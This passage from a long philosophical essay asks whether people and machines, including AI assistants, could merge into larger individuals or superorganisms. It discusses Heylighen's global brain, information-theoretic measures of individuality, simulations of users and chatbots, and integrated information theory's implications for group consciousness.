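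Clark seems more relaxed about personalised AI. In an interview that Downes quotes, Clark says outside information belongs to the extended mind if it is "properly integrated with the stuff known by the bio-core", and he expects people to get used to this soon. Gutoreva and colleagues cite Clark's paper *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) when they discuss digital twins, which are continuously updated models of a particular person.

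When a person and a computer adapt to each other, it matters which one changes more. Suppose a woman and her assistant disagree about 20 of 100 choices, such as which news to read or how to answer an email, and a year later they agree about all of them. If the assistant changed its recommendation in 18 cases and she changed her mind in 2, it has mostly adapted to her, as a notebook would. If the numbers are reversed, she has mostly adapted to it. Counting how often they agree would not distinguish the two cases. She may have had good reasons to change her mind, but if so, she should be able to say what they were.

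When an AI assistant serves millions of people, it is useful to distinguish its notes about one user from the model that reads them. The notes can meet all four conditions, at least where the user wrote or approved them. She shares the model with everyone else who uses it, and its maker can change it without asking any of them. If the model were literally part of each user's mind, an update would alter millions of minds in a day. Her notes may be part of her mind, but the model seems better described as something she consults.

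Sharing a model doesn't necessarily make its users one larger system. If the model learns nothing from their conversations, almost no information passes through it from one user to another, and under Hutchins's approach they would count as millions of separate pairs, each made up of one user and the model. If the maker retrains the model on those conversations, each user's choices start to affect the answers others get, as the adjusters' figures do in the claims office. Treating the users and the model as a single system then becomes more reasonable, though this still wouldn't give that system goals of its own.

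## The idea that people and their network form one organism

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, applied Darwin's theory to steam engines. His letter "Darwin Among the Machines" appeared in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. Butler argued that people copy and improve the machines they find useful, and that this shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals. He expected machines to overtake people, who would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought the machines would treat people well because they would still need people to feed them, repair them and build new machines. Licklider's fig tree and wasp depend on each other in much the same way, but Butler expected the machines to end up in charge.

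He proposed destroying every machine at once. If readers replied that this was impossible, he wrote, "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a nation takes similar advice and scraps everything invented in the previous 271 years. An opponent in the novel answers that machines are only extra limbs that people keep outside their bodies.

Butler's test measures dependence rather than servitude. A mill owner in 1863 could not have rid the world of steam engines, but he decided what his own engine was for and when it stopped. Butler had a stronger case when he wrote that more and more men spent their lives tending machines, although the mill owner still set those men's hours.

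Butler treated machines as a rival race. Other writers have put people and machines together in one body.

### One body, part by part

The philosopher Herbert Spencer, in *Principles of Sociology*, argued that a society grows as an animal does and divides into different parts that depend on one another. Ironworkers stop working if the miners do, just as the heart stops soon after the lungs. A firm can replace all its employees one by one and still deal with the same customers. People aren't in physical contact as cells are, but Spencer thought language carried signals between them well enough. According to the historian James Elwick, Spencer had learned about invertebrates whose parts were surprisingly independent and often had simple brains of their own.

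Peter Russell coined the phrase "global brain" in 1982 for a worldwide version of this organism. He and a later writer based their argument partly on a comparison between the 10 billion neurons the brain was thought to have and the nearly 10 billion people the world would soon have. Francis Heylighen, in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, notes that the usual estimate is now about 100 billion neurons, which undermines the comparison.

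Heylighen, a Belgian researcher in cybernetics (the study of control and communication), develops the idea in more detail in *The Global Superorganism* (2007). He starts from autopoiesis, or self-production. A cell is autopoietic because its chemical processes keep making the molecules that carry them out. People and their machines likewise make more people and machines. A country imports too much to qualify, so Heylighen applies the term only to the whole world. The biologists who coined the term also required a living system to make its own boundary. Heylighen relaxes this requirement, noting that a hermit crab lives in a shell it found.

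He adapts his list of organs from one by the systems theorist James Grier Miller. The first four rows below belong to the metabolism and the rest to the nervous system.

| Function | In an animal | In world society |
|---|---|---|
| Taking in materials | Eating, drinking, inhaling | Mining, harvesting, pumping |
| Converting them | Digestive system, lungs | Refineries, processing plants |
| Distributing them | Heart and blood vessels | Transport networks |
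| Removing waste | Excretion, exhaling | Sewers, smokestacks |
| Sensing | Sense organs | Reporters, researchers |
| Learning associations | Changes in synapses | Scientific discovery |
| Remembering | Neural memory | Libraries, schools |
| Deciding | Higher brain functions | Governments, markets, voters |
| Acting | Nerves that activate muscles | Executives |

Such a table of organs is too easy to fill in. A cruise ship has fuel tanks, a galley, sewage pipes, lookouts, a log and a captain, but it isn't alive. Heylighen would agree, because the ship doesn't produce its own parts. In that case, self-production determines whether something is an organism, and the table adds little evidence.

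Heylighen also says that whether society is strictly a superorganism matters less than whether it is useful to model it as one. He concedes that a weaker theory could explain most of the trends he describes, such as globalisation and outsourcing. In his view, the organism model adds predictions about particular organs. He expected most of these to come true within 10 to 20 years, or by about 2027. For example, he predicted a network of automated tunnels that would carry goods into people's basements as blood vessels carry nutrients, but no city has built one that serves most of its homes. He also predicted a web that learns from its users, which has partly happened.

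### The market as a control system

Heylighen uses William Powers's theory of living control systems to explain how an organism with no central controller could regulate itself. In this theory, an animal compares what it perceives with a goal, acts to reduce the difference, and repeats the process. In a market, demand serves as the goal. The price shows how far supply falls short, and producers respond by making more.

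Powers showed that such a loop works well only if small errors produce large corrections. Suppose a drought leaves a country 10,000 tonnes short of wheat. If producers supply one extra tonne for every tonne still missing, the shortage settles at 5,000 tonnes. If they supply nine, it settles at 1,000. In general, a disturbance *d* shrinks to *d*/(1 + *g*), where *g* is the correction per unit of error.

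This assumes that producers respond immediately, as Heylighen says they do, but wheat takes a season to grow. If the drought continues and farmers plant enough to grow nine extra tonnes for each tonne missing last year, they will harvest 90,000 extra tonnes and turn the shortage into a surplus of 80,000. With this delay, the strong response that steadied the market makes it swing wildly. Heylighen recognises that markets can become unstable, especially when buying triggers more buying. In March 2007, a few months before the financial crisis began, he nevertheless suggested that better communication might explain the economy's "surprisingly stable growth".

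The market also responds to what people want only when they can pay for it. A hungry person with no money adds nothing to demand, while a rich person who wants a second yacht adds a great deal. Heylighen accepts that markets neglect pollution and that governments have to correct them from outside. The market, the organism's main distributed controller, therefore needs governments to control it, and voters in different countries disagree about what governments should do.

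### A network that learns and decides

Heylighen wanted the web to learn the way a brain does. Connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons fire in quick succession, and he proposed the same rule for web pages. If many people read page B soon after page A, the link from A to B should get stronger, while links that few people use should weaken.

The web could then "think" by spreading activity along its links. In a prototype he built with Johan Bollen, entering "building", "work" and "paper" brought up "office". Suppose, to use invented numbers, that "office" has links of strength 0.5 from "building", 0.6 from "work" and 0.4 from "paper", while "house" has a link of 0.8 from "building" and none from the others. "Office" receives 1.5 units of activity and "house" only 0.8, so "office" ranks first even though "house" has the strongest single link.

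For decisions, Heylighen pointed to algorithms such as Google's PageRank, which rates a page highly if other highly rated pages link to it. Programs could use such ratings to choose a product and then order it. In his most ambitious example, someone would only have to think that it was time to go home, and a taxi would arrive, already paid for. Conveying that thought would take very few bits, so the slow connection between people and computers wouldn't prevent it.

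Search engines and online shops now learn from what people click on. But most of this learning happens inside companies, each of which decides what its own system should maximise, such as sales or time spent on the site. The result looks more like several brains with different owners than like one brain.

### Turchin's new level of control

Valentin Turchin, a Soviet physicist and dissident who later worked in the United States, had a theory of how separate units become a single system. In what he called a metasystem transition, a new level of control forms over existing units, and the units and their controller then work together as one system. Turchin gave the formation of multicellular organisms and of human society as examples. The resulting system can itself become a unit in a later transition.

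Heylighen applies the idea to nervous systems, where each new level controls something that the previous level could not change. In a simple reflex, a sensor connects to a muscle, and the same touch always produces the same twitch. In a complex reflex, a fixed program combines several such pathways. Learning changes the connections that the program left fixed, and thinking adds a further level.

In *The Phenomenon of Science*, Turchin described humanity as a "super-being" and the models that science builds as its "super-brain". He later predicted that people would physically join into such beings by connecting their nervous systems directly.

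On this theory, a metasystem transition requires something that controls how the connected units behave, not just more connections. The telephone network links billions of people but doesn't control whom they call. The invented claims office is a better candidate, because the monthly retraining shifts the starting figure for every adjuster. That may be a small metasystem transition, but the managers still decide what the system is for. Worldwide, markets, treaties and large technology companies each control some of what people do, but none controls the others.

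Cheating is another problem. Heylighen reports that biologists generally think humanity isn't yet a superorganism and that such transitions are rare, because members of a group can live off the efforts of others. He thinks pressure to conform could solve this, since a cheat is usually in a minority of one. But a group can also pressure its members to go along with something harmful.

### What would happen to the people

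Heylighen expects people in the superorganism to become freer and more varied. He argues from Ashby's law of requisite variety, under which a controller needs at least as many responses as there are situations requiring different ones. A manager who can give only 5 different orders can't deal with 20 such situations, so she has to let her staff decide. For instance, a hospital can tell a cleaning firm which rooms to clean and to what standard, and let the firm choose its methods. Heylighen concludes that an efficient superorganism would leave as many decisions as possible to its members. He also thinks that most rules, like traffic laws, give people more freedom than they take away.

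The cleaning firm gains freedom over how it works, but the hospital still decides what counts as clean. Heylighen says that organisations in general become more autonomous in their methods and more dependent on society to determine which functions are in demand. So a person could become much freer in her methods and still be absorbed. Heylighen would tolerate hermits and communes, but he expects few people to give up the comforts of society, and he calls global integration "inescapable".

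His argument from efficiency also holds only while people are good at supplying variety. If machines could handle those 20 situations more efficiently, Ashby's law would give the superorganism no reason to leave them to people.

Heylighen is less certain about the outcome in another piece, *The Social Superorganism and its Global Brain*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web. He notes that people are much more independent than ants or cells. He leaves open whether humanity will become one "super-being" or the network will just make individuals more capable, producing many "meta-beings".

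The biologist Gregory Stock called the worldwide organism Metaman in his 1993 book of that name. In his account, Metaman uses markets to turn human will to its own ends, so it doesn't need to overrule anyone. For example, a student who wants a good salary might train as a software engineer, and the network gains an engineer. But employers' demand for engineers explains that choice equally well without Metaman. Better evidence would be a case in which markets steered people towards something that no person or company wanted. Even that wouldn't be enough to show a goal, since traffic jams fit the description and nobody thinks they are one. The market would also have to reach the same result another way when the first was blocked.

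Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was more worried in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He listed four ways technology might produce superhuman intelligence. One was that large computer networks and their users might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He didn't explain what would make a network wake up, beyond suggesting that it might happen unexpectedly while researchers were adjusting something.

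Vinge also thought that improving people with computers was very likely much easier than building superhuman machines. In chess, building the machines proved easier, and companies deliberately trained today's most capable AI systems. Vinge's view of life inside a larger mind is bleaker than Heylighen's. He imagined minds about as capable as ours working as components, some so single-minded that people today would consider them mentally ill. He doubted that any of them would be biological humans, so his account is more about what might replace people as components than what might happen to people.

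### Kelly's search for evidence

Around 2008, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, tried to make the idea falsifiable. In *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism*, he proposes that all the world's connected computers form a superorganism with behaviour of its own. He divides the claim into four levels: a manufactured superorganism, an autonomous one, one that is also smart, and one that is also conscious. His hunch was that the network had passed the first two levels and was entering the third.

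Kelly counts a device as part of the superorganism while it is communicating with the rest, so a laptop leaves during a flight and rejoins when it reconnects on the ground. This boundary makes the network easy to measure, but any network has a boundary of this sort, including a railway. It would be stronger evidence of an organism if the network defended its own boundary. Kelly mentions defences against viruses, but engineers and security companies build and maintain those.

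To find autonomy, he looks for self-repair, self-defence, self-maintenance, self-improvement and control over goals. His evidence varies a good deal in quality.

- Hidden networks of up to a million hijacked computers can flood a target with messages until it goes offline. They act on a huge scale, but on the orders of whoever hijacked them.
- Internet traffic follows a power law, with many small bursts and a few enormous ones. Kelly himself says we shouldn't make too much of this yet. Earthquakes follow a power law too.
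- Computers on a network back off when their messages collide, which keeps traffic moving. This is real self-regulation, though engineers designed it.
- In a 2002 study of some 300 million packets of internet data, about 5% of the small share that were malformed had no known cause. Kelly suggests that the network might have created some of them, but admits that undiscovered bugs or hackers could also explain them. An unexplained packet is about as much evidence for a global mind as an unexplained noise is for a ghost.

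His best evidence of goals is the behaviour of Google, Amazon and similar companies, which he groups under the name "el Goog". El Goog looks for cheap energy, hires clever people and uses its profits to attract more investment. Unlike the traffic patterns, this is flexible behaviour aimed at an outcome. But the companies' executives and shareholders want them to do these things, and the companies compete with one another. Their behaviour is evidence that companies are agents, which many people already believed, but it doesn't show that the network connecting them is one.

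Kelly predicted that the network would answer more questions, handle more money and become harder to turn off. All of this has happened, but it would also have happened if the network were only a very useful tool. His most promising test is for consciousness, and nobody seems to have run it. He suggests that a conscious network would keep a map of itself and use it to govern its behaviour. If researchers found such a map, they could disturb it and see whether the rest of the network was disturbed too.

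### Feeling, goals and self-regulation

Spencer did more than anyone to popularise the comparison between a society and an organism, but he also saw where it fails. In a higher animal, feeling is concentrated in the nervous system, and the rest of the body exists for its benefit. In a society, every member can be happy or miserable. Spencer supposed that manual workers felt somewhat less than people who worked with their minds, which looks like prejudice, but he still concluded that there is "no social sensorium" and that a society exists for its members. A person in a superorganism, unlike a fingernail in a body, has interests that the whole could override.

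This is a strong reason not to sacrifice people for the good of the whole, but a weaker reason to deny that the whole could be an agent, because an agent need not feel anything. A company, for example, can pursue profit for decades without a nervous system. Whether a group could be conscious is a separate dispute.

A bigger difficulty is that the superorganism has no single goal. Heylighen says that an organism's overall goal is to survive and reproduce its organisation, but also that society's goal emerges from what the public demands. These goals can conflict, as when people demand cheap fuel that damages the climate they depend on. His model doesn't determine which goal the superorganism would then pursue, so treating it as an agent gives no prediction in these cases, where one would be most useful.

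Self-regulation doesn't supply the missing goal. When heavy rain raises a lake, more water runs out through its outlet and the level falls. If a landslide partly blocks the outlet, the lake settles at a higher level and nothing restores the old one. A beaver whose dam springs a leak will plug it with whatever is at hand. The lake and the beaver both keep a water level fairly steady, but only the beaver changes its method when the old one fails. Most of what Heylighen and Kelly describe at the level of the whole world resembles the lake, and most of what adapts as the beaver does is a person, company or government.

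The world has occasionally adapted more like a beaver. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Worldwide production of these chemicals changed because of their effect on the atmosphere, which is the kind of adaptation Kenton and colleagues look for. But governments negotiated the treaty for their own reasons, and they did so before the World Wide Web existed.

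## How to measure whether two systems have become one

*The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to find the boundaries of individuals by measurement. Such a method could help show where a larger individual made of people and machines would begin or end, which comparing society with an animal doesn't. In its thought experiment, visitors to a distant planet try to identify the individuals there without assuming that living things have skins, cell walls or even offspring. The visitors could record how everything changes and look for collections of things that carry information from their own past into their future. On this view, individuality is a matter of degree, and one individual can be part of another, as a cell is part of a body. Krakauer and colleagues expect the method to reveal individuals that people have overlooked, possibly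 including whole societies.

### Predicting one's own future

The basic quantity is mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of uncertainty. Someone who sees the result in a mirror learns 1 bit about it, while someone who sees a different coin learns nothing about it. In symbols, *I*(X; Y) = *H*(X) + *H*(Y) − *H*(X, Y), where *H* is uncertainty in bits.

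To apply this to a person, call her present state S, her state one step later S′ and the present state of her surroundings E. A vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". Krakauer and colleagues define these quantities:

- Organismal individuality, *I*(S′; S), is how much her present state predicts about her next one.
- Colonial individuality, *I*(S′; S | E), is how much her present state adds to the prediction for someone who already knows her surroundings.
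- Environmental determination, *I*(S′; E | S), is how much her surroundings add for someone who already knows her present state.

Organismal individuality and environmental determination add up to all the information that a person and her surroundings together provide about her next state. The organismal and colonial scores differ when she and her surroundings contain the same information, or when some information about her next state is available only from the two combined. Krakauer and colleagues chose the names with biology in mind. A well-adapted organism has taken in a lot of information about its surroundings through evolution or learning. Many microbes share little information with their surroundings and regulate themselves by constantly interacting with them. A vortex in a fluid scores high on environmental determination because temperature differences around it mostly sustain it.

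### Two bits that swap places

Suppose a person and a machine each have a state that is either 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely. At every step they swap states. The person's next state is the machine's current one, so her own current state gives 0 bits of information about it. The same is true of the machine. But the pair's current state completely determines its next state, so it gives 2 bits. If they each keep their own state instead, each one's current state gives 1 bit of information about its next state. The pair's current state still gives 2 bits, but that is only the sum of what the two parts give separately.

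The table shows the person's scores, in bits, under these two rules and two others.

| What determines her next bit | Organismal | Colonial | Environmental determination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own bit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The machine's bit, as in swapping | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Whether her bit and the machine's differ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Her own bit, which the machine always matches | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the person's next bit depends on whether her current bit differs from the machine's, neither current bit predicts it alone, but the two together predict it completely. When the machine's bit always matches hers, her own bit adds nothing to the prediction once the machine's is known. Her colonial individuality is then zero, even though she makes all the decisions. This could happen with an assistant that has learned its user's preferences perfectly, so a low score doesn't always mean that she has lost anything.

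The swapping pair is one unit by this measure, but it has no goals, since it would keep swapping whatever the consequences. It also stops being one unit if we look only at every second step, because each bit is then back where it started. Each bit's future state can be predicted from its own current state, and considering the pair adds nothing to the prediction. Krakauer and colleagues warn that the choice of time scale is critical. A programmer and an AI system that exchange drafts every few minutes might likewise look like one unit over an hour but two over a year.

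### Finding the boundary

Counting more things as part of the system never lowers the organismal or colonial score. Suppose a light switch in another country is equally likely to be on or off, and nobody ever touches it. Including it would add 1 bit to each score. A search for the highest score would therefore include the whole world, and Krakauer and colleagues accept that finding precise boundaries would require some penalty for size.

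*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* describes a stricter rule. A system is an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and if adding anything makes the prediction worse. This rule needs a score that can fall when something is added, such as the share of its next state that a system predicts. The swapping pair predicts 100% of its next state, and each part alone predicts none of its own. If we add a coin and toss it at every step, the system predicts only 2 of its 3 bits, so the boundary belongs around the pair. Two bits that each keep their value already predict 100% of their own next states, so they remain two individuals.

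Checking every possible boundary soon becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. According to *A coarse-graining account of individuality*, there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide *n* variables into a system and its environment. The invented claims office has forty adjusters and one AI system, so even a single variable for each gives about 2.2 trillion possible divisions.

A more serious problem is that two things can share information without affecting each other. Two strangers who watch the same news broadcast may have very similar thoughts that evening, but they aren't one system. *Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) discusses the extreme case of two exact copies. Their contents are indistinguishable, but disturbing one changes its future without necessarily changing the other's.

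Doubrovinski proves that neither information nor a record of which interventions make a difference is enough alone, and therefore combines the two. The work concerns cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to a fixed rule. An earlier region transmits to a later one if an observer of the later region can almost fully reconstruct at least three quarters of all possible disturbances to the earlier one. The two regions are separate if the later one shows almost no trace of most disturbances.

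The insurer could test this in the claims office by secretly changing one adjuster's figures and seeing whether the other adjusters' figures change after the next retraining. In the earlier example, one adjuster who signed for 10% more raised everyone's starting figure by 0.25% in a month. Ordinary variation between claims could easily hide an effect that small. The forty adjusters would then be one system in principle, but so loosely connected that the connection would hardly matter over a single month.

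Researchers have begun to apply related measures to living things. *Community First Theory* reports on groups of dividing *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism. Soon after dividing, 97% of the cells were strongly coupled to their siblings. By the middle phase, the futures of 27% were effectively self-determined, although their states were still correlated with their siblings'. Coupling partly returned before the next division. If people and machines behave similarly, they may merge and separate repeatedly, so a measurement at one moment could be misleading.

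### A simulated user and chatbot

Hu-Bolz and Stovold used a simulation to ask whether a person and a chatbot could merge into one individual in the sense of Krakauer and colleagues. The simulation has three parts, each with two possible states. The user knows a lot or little about a task, the chatbot has a strong or weak underlying model, and the environment is complex or simple. The current states, multiplied by chosen weights, determine the probabilities of the next states. The user learns by Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps an estimate of the long-term reward from each action and increasingly picks the action with the higher estimate.

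Hu-Bolz and Stovold compared five settings and averaged their results over 50 runs. In one simple setting, the chatbot and environment changed at random and only the user learned. The other four had weak coupling, strong coupling, strong coupling in a more changeable environment, and strong coupling to a chatbot that changed slowly. With the slow-changing chatbot, the whole system became more predictable while the user and chatbot continued to share a lot of information. Hu-Bolz and Stovold interpret this as the user and chatbot acting as "a cohesive unit".

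The weights explain much of this result. The chatbot's weight on the user was 6 in the strong-coupling settings and 0.1 in the weak-coupling one. If everything else is balanced, a weight of 6 raises the user's chance of being knowledgeable at the next step from 50% to 99.8%, while a weight of 0.1 raises it to only 52.5%. We would therefore expect the user to move in step with the chatbot when the weight is 6.

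Hu-Bolz and Stovold also use a different measure from Krakauer and colleagues. They mainly report how much information the user and chatbot share, whereas Krakauer and colleagues measure how well a system predicts its own future. The swapping bits share no information at any one moment, but the pair's current state completely predicts its future. The two strangers who watched the same broadcast share plenty of information but do not form a unit. The simulation shows that a user and a chatbot can become closely aligned, but it is weaker evidence that they become one individual.

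In another run, Hu-Bolz and Stovold found what they call parasitic behaviour, in which one partner takes in information from the other and gives little back. The user's state stayed unpredictable while the chatbot's became more predictable. The two shared the most information early on, then less as the chatbot settled into a routine. The user's past strongly influenced the chatbot, with little influence in the other direction.

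For this run they set the chatbot's weight on the user to 0.1, so the user was bound to learn little from it. They also set the weight of the chatbot's current state on its next state to 5. With everything else balanced, a chatbot in the strong state then has a 99.3% chance of staying there, so it is predictable by design. The run also fits badly with their story of a user who comes to rely on a chatbot and loses skills, because this user barely responds to the chatbot. Unless the user loses something, biologists would call the relationship commensal.

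Hu-Bolz and Stovold acknowledge that they haven't yet calibrated the model with real data, and they plan to study real users. Those studies could show who is adapting to whom. For example, researchers might find in conversation records that users increasingly follow a chatbot's earlier answers while the chatbot responds less and less to the users.

### Adding control to the map

Information measures can show that two parts move together, but not whether the person could stop them from doing so. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) includes the person's control over the interaction as one of three dimensions in a map of possible partnerships between people and AI. The other two are how complex the AI's thinking is and how much passes between the AI and the person.

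| Type of partnership | The AI | Exchange | The person's control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Simple | Low | High | A robot vacuum cleaner |
| Co-operative | Complex | Low or moderate | Needs active upkeep | A language model used as a collaborator |
| Integrated and regulated | Complex | High | High | A future brain implant that its user can overrule |
| Integrated and dysregulated, or "humanbot" | Complex | High | Low | An isolated user whose chatbot always encourages her |

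Intelligent people can also be part of a humanbot. Loneliness, emotional difficulties or attachment to a chatbot may make someone less able to correct the interaction, so that mistakes and delusions grow. Solé and colleagues consider integrated partnerships both the most scalable and the most fragile.

The strongly coupled users that Hu-Bolz and Stovold simulated could belong in either of the last two rows, because a high score for shared information is consistent with both. To tell the two cases apart, one could have the AI start giving wrong answers and see how soon the person notices and overrules it.

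The map is only a rough guide. Solé and colleagues describe their spaces as non-metric, so distances on them aren't exact. They also label one axis as the person's cognitive complexity in their diagram but describe it as the person's control in their text. They think a stable larger individual would require some way to align the partners' interests and suppress conflict between them, and they don't assume that close integration is enough to create one.

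### Integrated information and the exclusion postulate

In all these partnerships, the person presumably still has her own experiences. Integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, implies that she could lose them by becoming part of a larger system.

Integrated information theory (IIT) derives what a physical system would need to be conscious from features that all experiences seem to share. Tononi and Koch (2015) point out, for example, that experience is unified. Seeing the word HONEYMOON is more than seeing HONEY on the left and MOON on the right. They infer that a conscious system as a whole must affect itself in ways that its parts would not if they were separate.

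In rough outline, the theory measures this by working out what a system's present state implies about its previous and next states, then dividing the system into parts in the way that makes the least difference. What the whole specifies beyond its parts is its integrated information, written φ. By this reasoning, the two swapping bits should have some integrated information, because once they are separated their states no longer predict what comes next, while two bits that keep their values should have none. The calculation uses all the states a system could be in and treats them as equally likely at the outset, whereas Krakauer's measure depends on how often each state occurs.

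IIT also requires experience to be definite. A person who sees a whole visual field doesn't also have a second experience of only its left half. Tononi and Koch conclude that a conscious system must have definite borders too. Part of a brain, the whole brain, and the brain together with a computer are overlapping systems, and each may have some integrated information. According to the exclusion postulate, only the one with the most is conscious. In *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) state the rule that a patch of matter is conscious only if its φ is greater than that of every patch that overlaps it. They say that exclusion, unlike the theory's other starting points, isn't obvious from introspection, though they find it a reasonable assumption.

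Suppose ten people connect their brains through implants. Using invented numbers, say each brain has a φ of 100 and the connected group has a φ of 60. Integrated information theory then implies that each person is conscious but the group is not. If engineers add connections until the group's φ reaches 101, the theory implies that only the group is conscious, even though the ten people might still talk to each other and insist that they are conscious.

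This is absorption in a very literal sense, but the ten lose experience, which is different from the power to set goals, act alone or leave. They might all still be able to unplug themselves. A conscript has lost much of that power but remains fully conscious. Some supporters of IIT connect experience and this power more closely. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) bases free will on IIT and its rule of exclusion, so the ten would apparently lose their free will along with their consciousness.

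### Why today's networks would not qualify

People who talk or type to one another are probably far from forming a conscious group under IIT. IIT scores a system by the division that makes the least difference to it, so strongly integrated parts joined by a few weak links get a low score as a whole. If a phone call drops, both brains continue much as before. The same should be true of a person and a computer connected by a keyboard, and probably by today's implants as well.

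The AI systems themselves add little. According to *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), IIT implies that current feedforward neural networks have low φ. Signals in these networks travel only from input to output, but Tononi and Koch require every part of a conscious system to affect the rest and be affected by it. A chatbot feeds each word it produces back in before choosing the next, but IIT is about physical components, so the wiring of the chips matters more than the program running on them.

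A more capable AI wouldn't necessarily change this. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a flat grid of XOR gates, simple circuits that output 1 when their two inputs differ. He estimates that the grid's integrated information is about the square root of the number of gates, so a million gates would score about 1,000. The same gates arranged in a line would score close to zero. Tononi accepts that the grid would be conscious, although it does nothing intelligent. By his theory, then, a large grid with no practical use might threaten users' consciousness if it were wired tightly enough to their brains, while a highly intelligent AI network might not.

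These conclusions are based on how the systems are wired, because nobody can measure φ in them. Barrett and colleagues point out that Φ, the theory's measure of the amount of consciousness, isn't well defined for real physical systems and that no one has computed it for any such system. Researchers have computed only proxies.

For the best-known proxy, researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record its electrical response. The response is varied and spreads widely in conscious people, but is simpler and stays near the site of the pulse during deep sleep or under anaesthesia. Doctors have used the method to assess patients with brain injuries. The experiments provide good evidence that consciousness is related to integration, but Barrett and colleagues note that the results also fit weaker versions of IIT and arguably other theories. The method also doesn't test exclusion.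 To do that, researchers would need to find out whether someone stopped being conscious when she became part of a more integrated whole, even though she might still report being conscious.

### One more ballot

The philosopher Schwitzgebel (2014) argues in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* that exclusion has absurd consequences. He imagines an election with so many voters and ballot measures, organised in the right way, that it integrates more information than a human brain. Under exclusion, all the voters would lose consciousness as soon as the election passed that threshold, so a single extra ballot could make every voter unconscious, though nobody would behave differently or notice anything.

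A defender of IIT could reply that in ordinary elections, votes flow from the voters to a total, which has little immediate effect on the voters' brains. This is a fair point about real elections, but Schwitzgebel stipulated that his election has the right organisation. The problem of the single ballot would also arise for any network that grew gradually until it was more integrated than its members.

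Tononi and Koch defend exclusion with Occam's razor, the principle that we shouldn't assume more entities than we need. They argue that if a neuron's effects already count towards one conscious system, counting them towards an overlapping one would be double counting. Schwitzgebel replies that it is often unclear which entities are unnecessary. Believing in protons and electrons, for example, doesn't usually lead us to deny that hydrogen atoms exist. He also finds it odd to reject group consciousness as absurd while accepting that a light sensor has one bit of consciousness.

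Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, argues that exclusion conflicts with IIT's claim that consciousness is intrinsic, meaning that it exists for the system itself and doesn't depend on anything outside it. Exclusion makes a system's consciousness depend on whether it belongs to a larger system with more integrated information. One of two physically identical brains could therefore lack consciousness only because it was part of a more integrated group. Blackmon concludes that IIT should give up exclusion if it is to keep consciousness intrinsic. The ten people with implants could then all stay conscious even if their group became conscious too.

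There may also be no exact moment of change. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) argue in *Counting Subjects* that the number of conscious subjects can be indeterminate, somewhere between one and several. If they are right, a group that slowly merged might spend a long time with no definite number of minds.

### Could a country be conscious already?

Schwitzgebel addresses his argument to materialists, who believe that consciousness depends entirely on how matter is organised. They usually accept that rabbits are conscious, and that aliens with very different bodies could be. He invents two such aliens. A "supersquid" thinks mostly with its thousand tentacles, which can detach and swim away while staying in contact by light signals. An "anthead" looks like a woolly mammoth and enjoys Shakespeare, but its head and hump contain ten million insects instead of neurons. If these creatures talk and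 act much as people do, he thinks materialists should accept that they are conscious. In that case, a conscious being can be spread out in space and made of smaller animals, and the United States may be conscious too.

He compares the amount of information exchanged within a human brain with the amount exchanged between people in the United States. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. The United States has about 300 million people with 100 million light-sensitive cells in each eye. If other people's actions cause one three-hundredth of what those cells detect, that also makes about 10¹⁴ connections. He estimates a rate of 10¹² bits per second, assuming only that one person in 300 is watching internet video at any time.

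These figures are generous, and Schwitzgebel admits that people attend to very little of what they see. If people express themselves at about 10 bits per second, as Zheng and Meister estimate, 300 million of them produce at most 3 billion bits per second, about 1/300 of the video figure. But Schwitzgebel doesn't claim that a large quantity of information is enough for consciousness, since a huge download isn't conscious. He adds that the United States uses information to pursue goals and monitor itself, as when it counts its inhabitants, watches for asteroids, negotiates with other countries and goes to war. He thinks it does this at least as intelligently as a small mammal.

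Several philosophers sent Schwitzgebel objections to calling the United States conscious. Daniel Dennett thought it unhelpful when the country works so differently from a person. Schwitzgebel answered that we can call it conscious without assuming that its experiences resemble ours. Fred Dretske objected that a country's representations depend on the minds of other beings, as a thermometer's reading means something only because people use it. Schwitzgebel replied that citizens, unlike the thermometer's users, are parts of the system.

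David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing it, an objection that applies especially well to today's partnerships between people and AI. Most of a country's intelligence may come from its individual citizens, and little from the way they are connected. Schwitzgebel illustrates this with an anthead whose hump contains just two small people, who run it by talking to each other. It seems natural to say that the hump contains two minds and no third one. A programmer who exchanges messages with an AI system looks more like this anthead than like the one with ten million insects, since most of the thinking happens inside the programmer or inside the AI.

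Schwitzgebel's conclusion depends on what we believe about imaginary aliens such as supersquids, and a materialist who is unsure whether they are conscious can be equally unsure about the United States. He has also explained that he cares less about the United States in particular than his title suggests. In *Reply to Kammerer*, Schwitzgebel (2016) says his main point is about actual groups or ones that people could easily arrange. François Kammerer had proposed a more careful rule against conscious beings inside other conscious beings, but even that rule allows some groups to be conscious.

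Christian List has used integrated information theory (IIT) to argue that groups such as companies aren't conscious even when they are agents. *What it might be like to be a group agent* objects that groups could in principle become integrated enough to be conscious. Under IIT, a company that did so would make its employees unconscious, at least while they were connected to it. On Schwitzgebel's view, the company and its employees could all be conscious at once, and an employee could be part of the larger mind for years while keeping her own mind and remaining free to resign.

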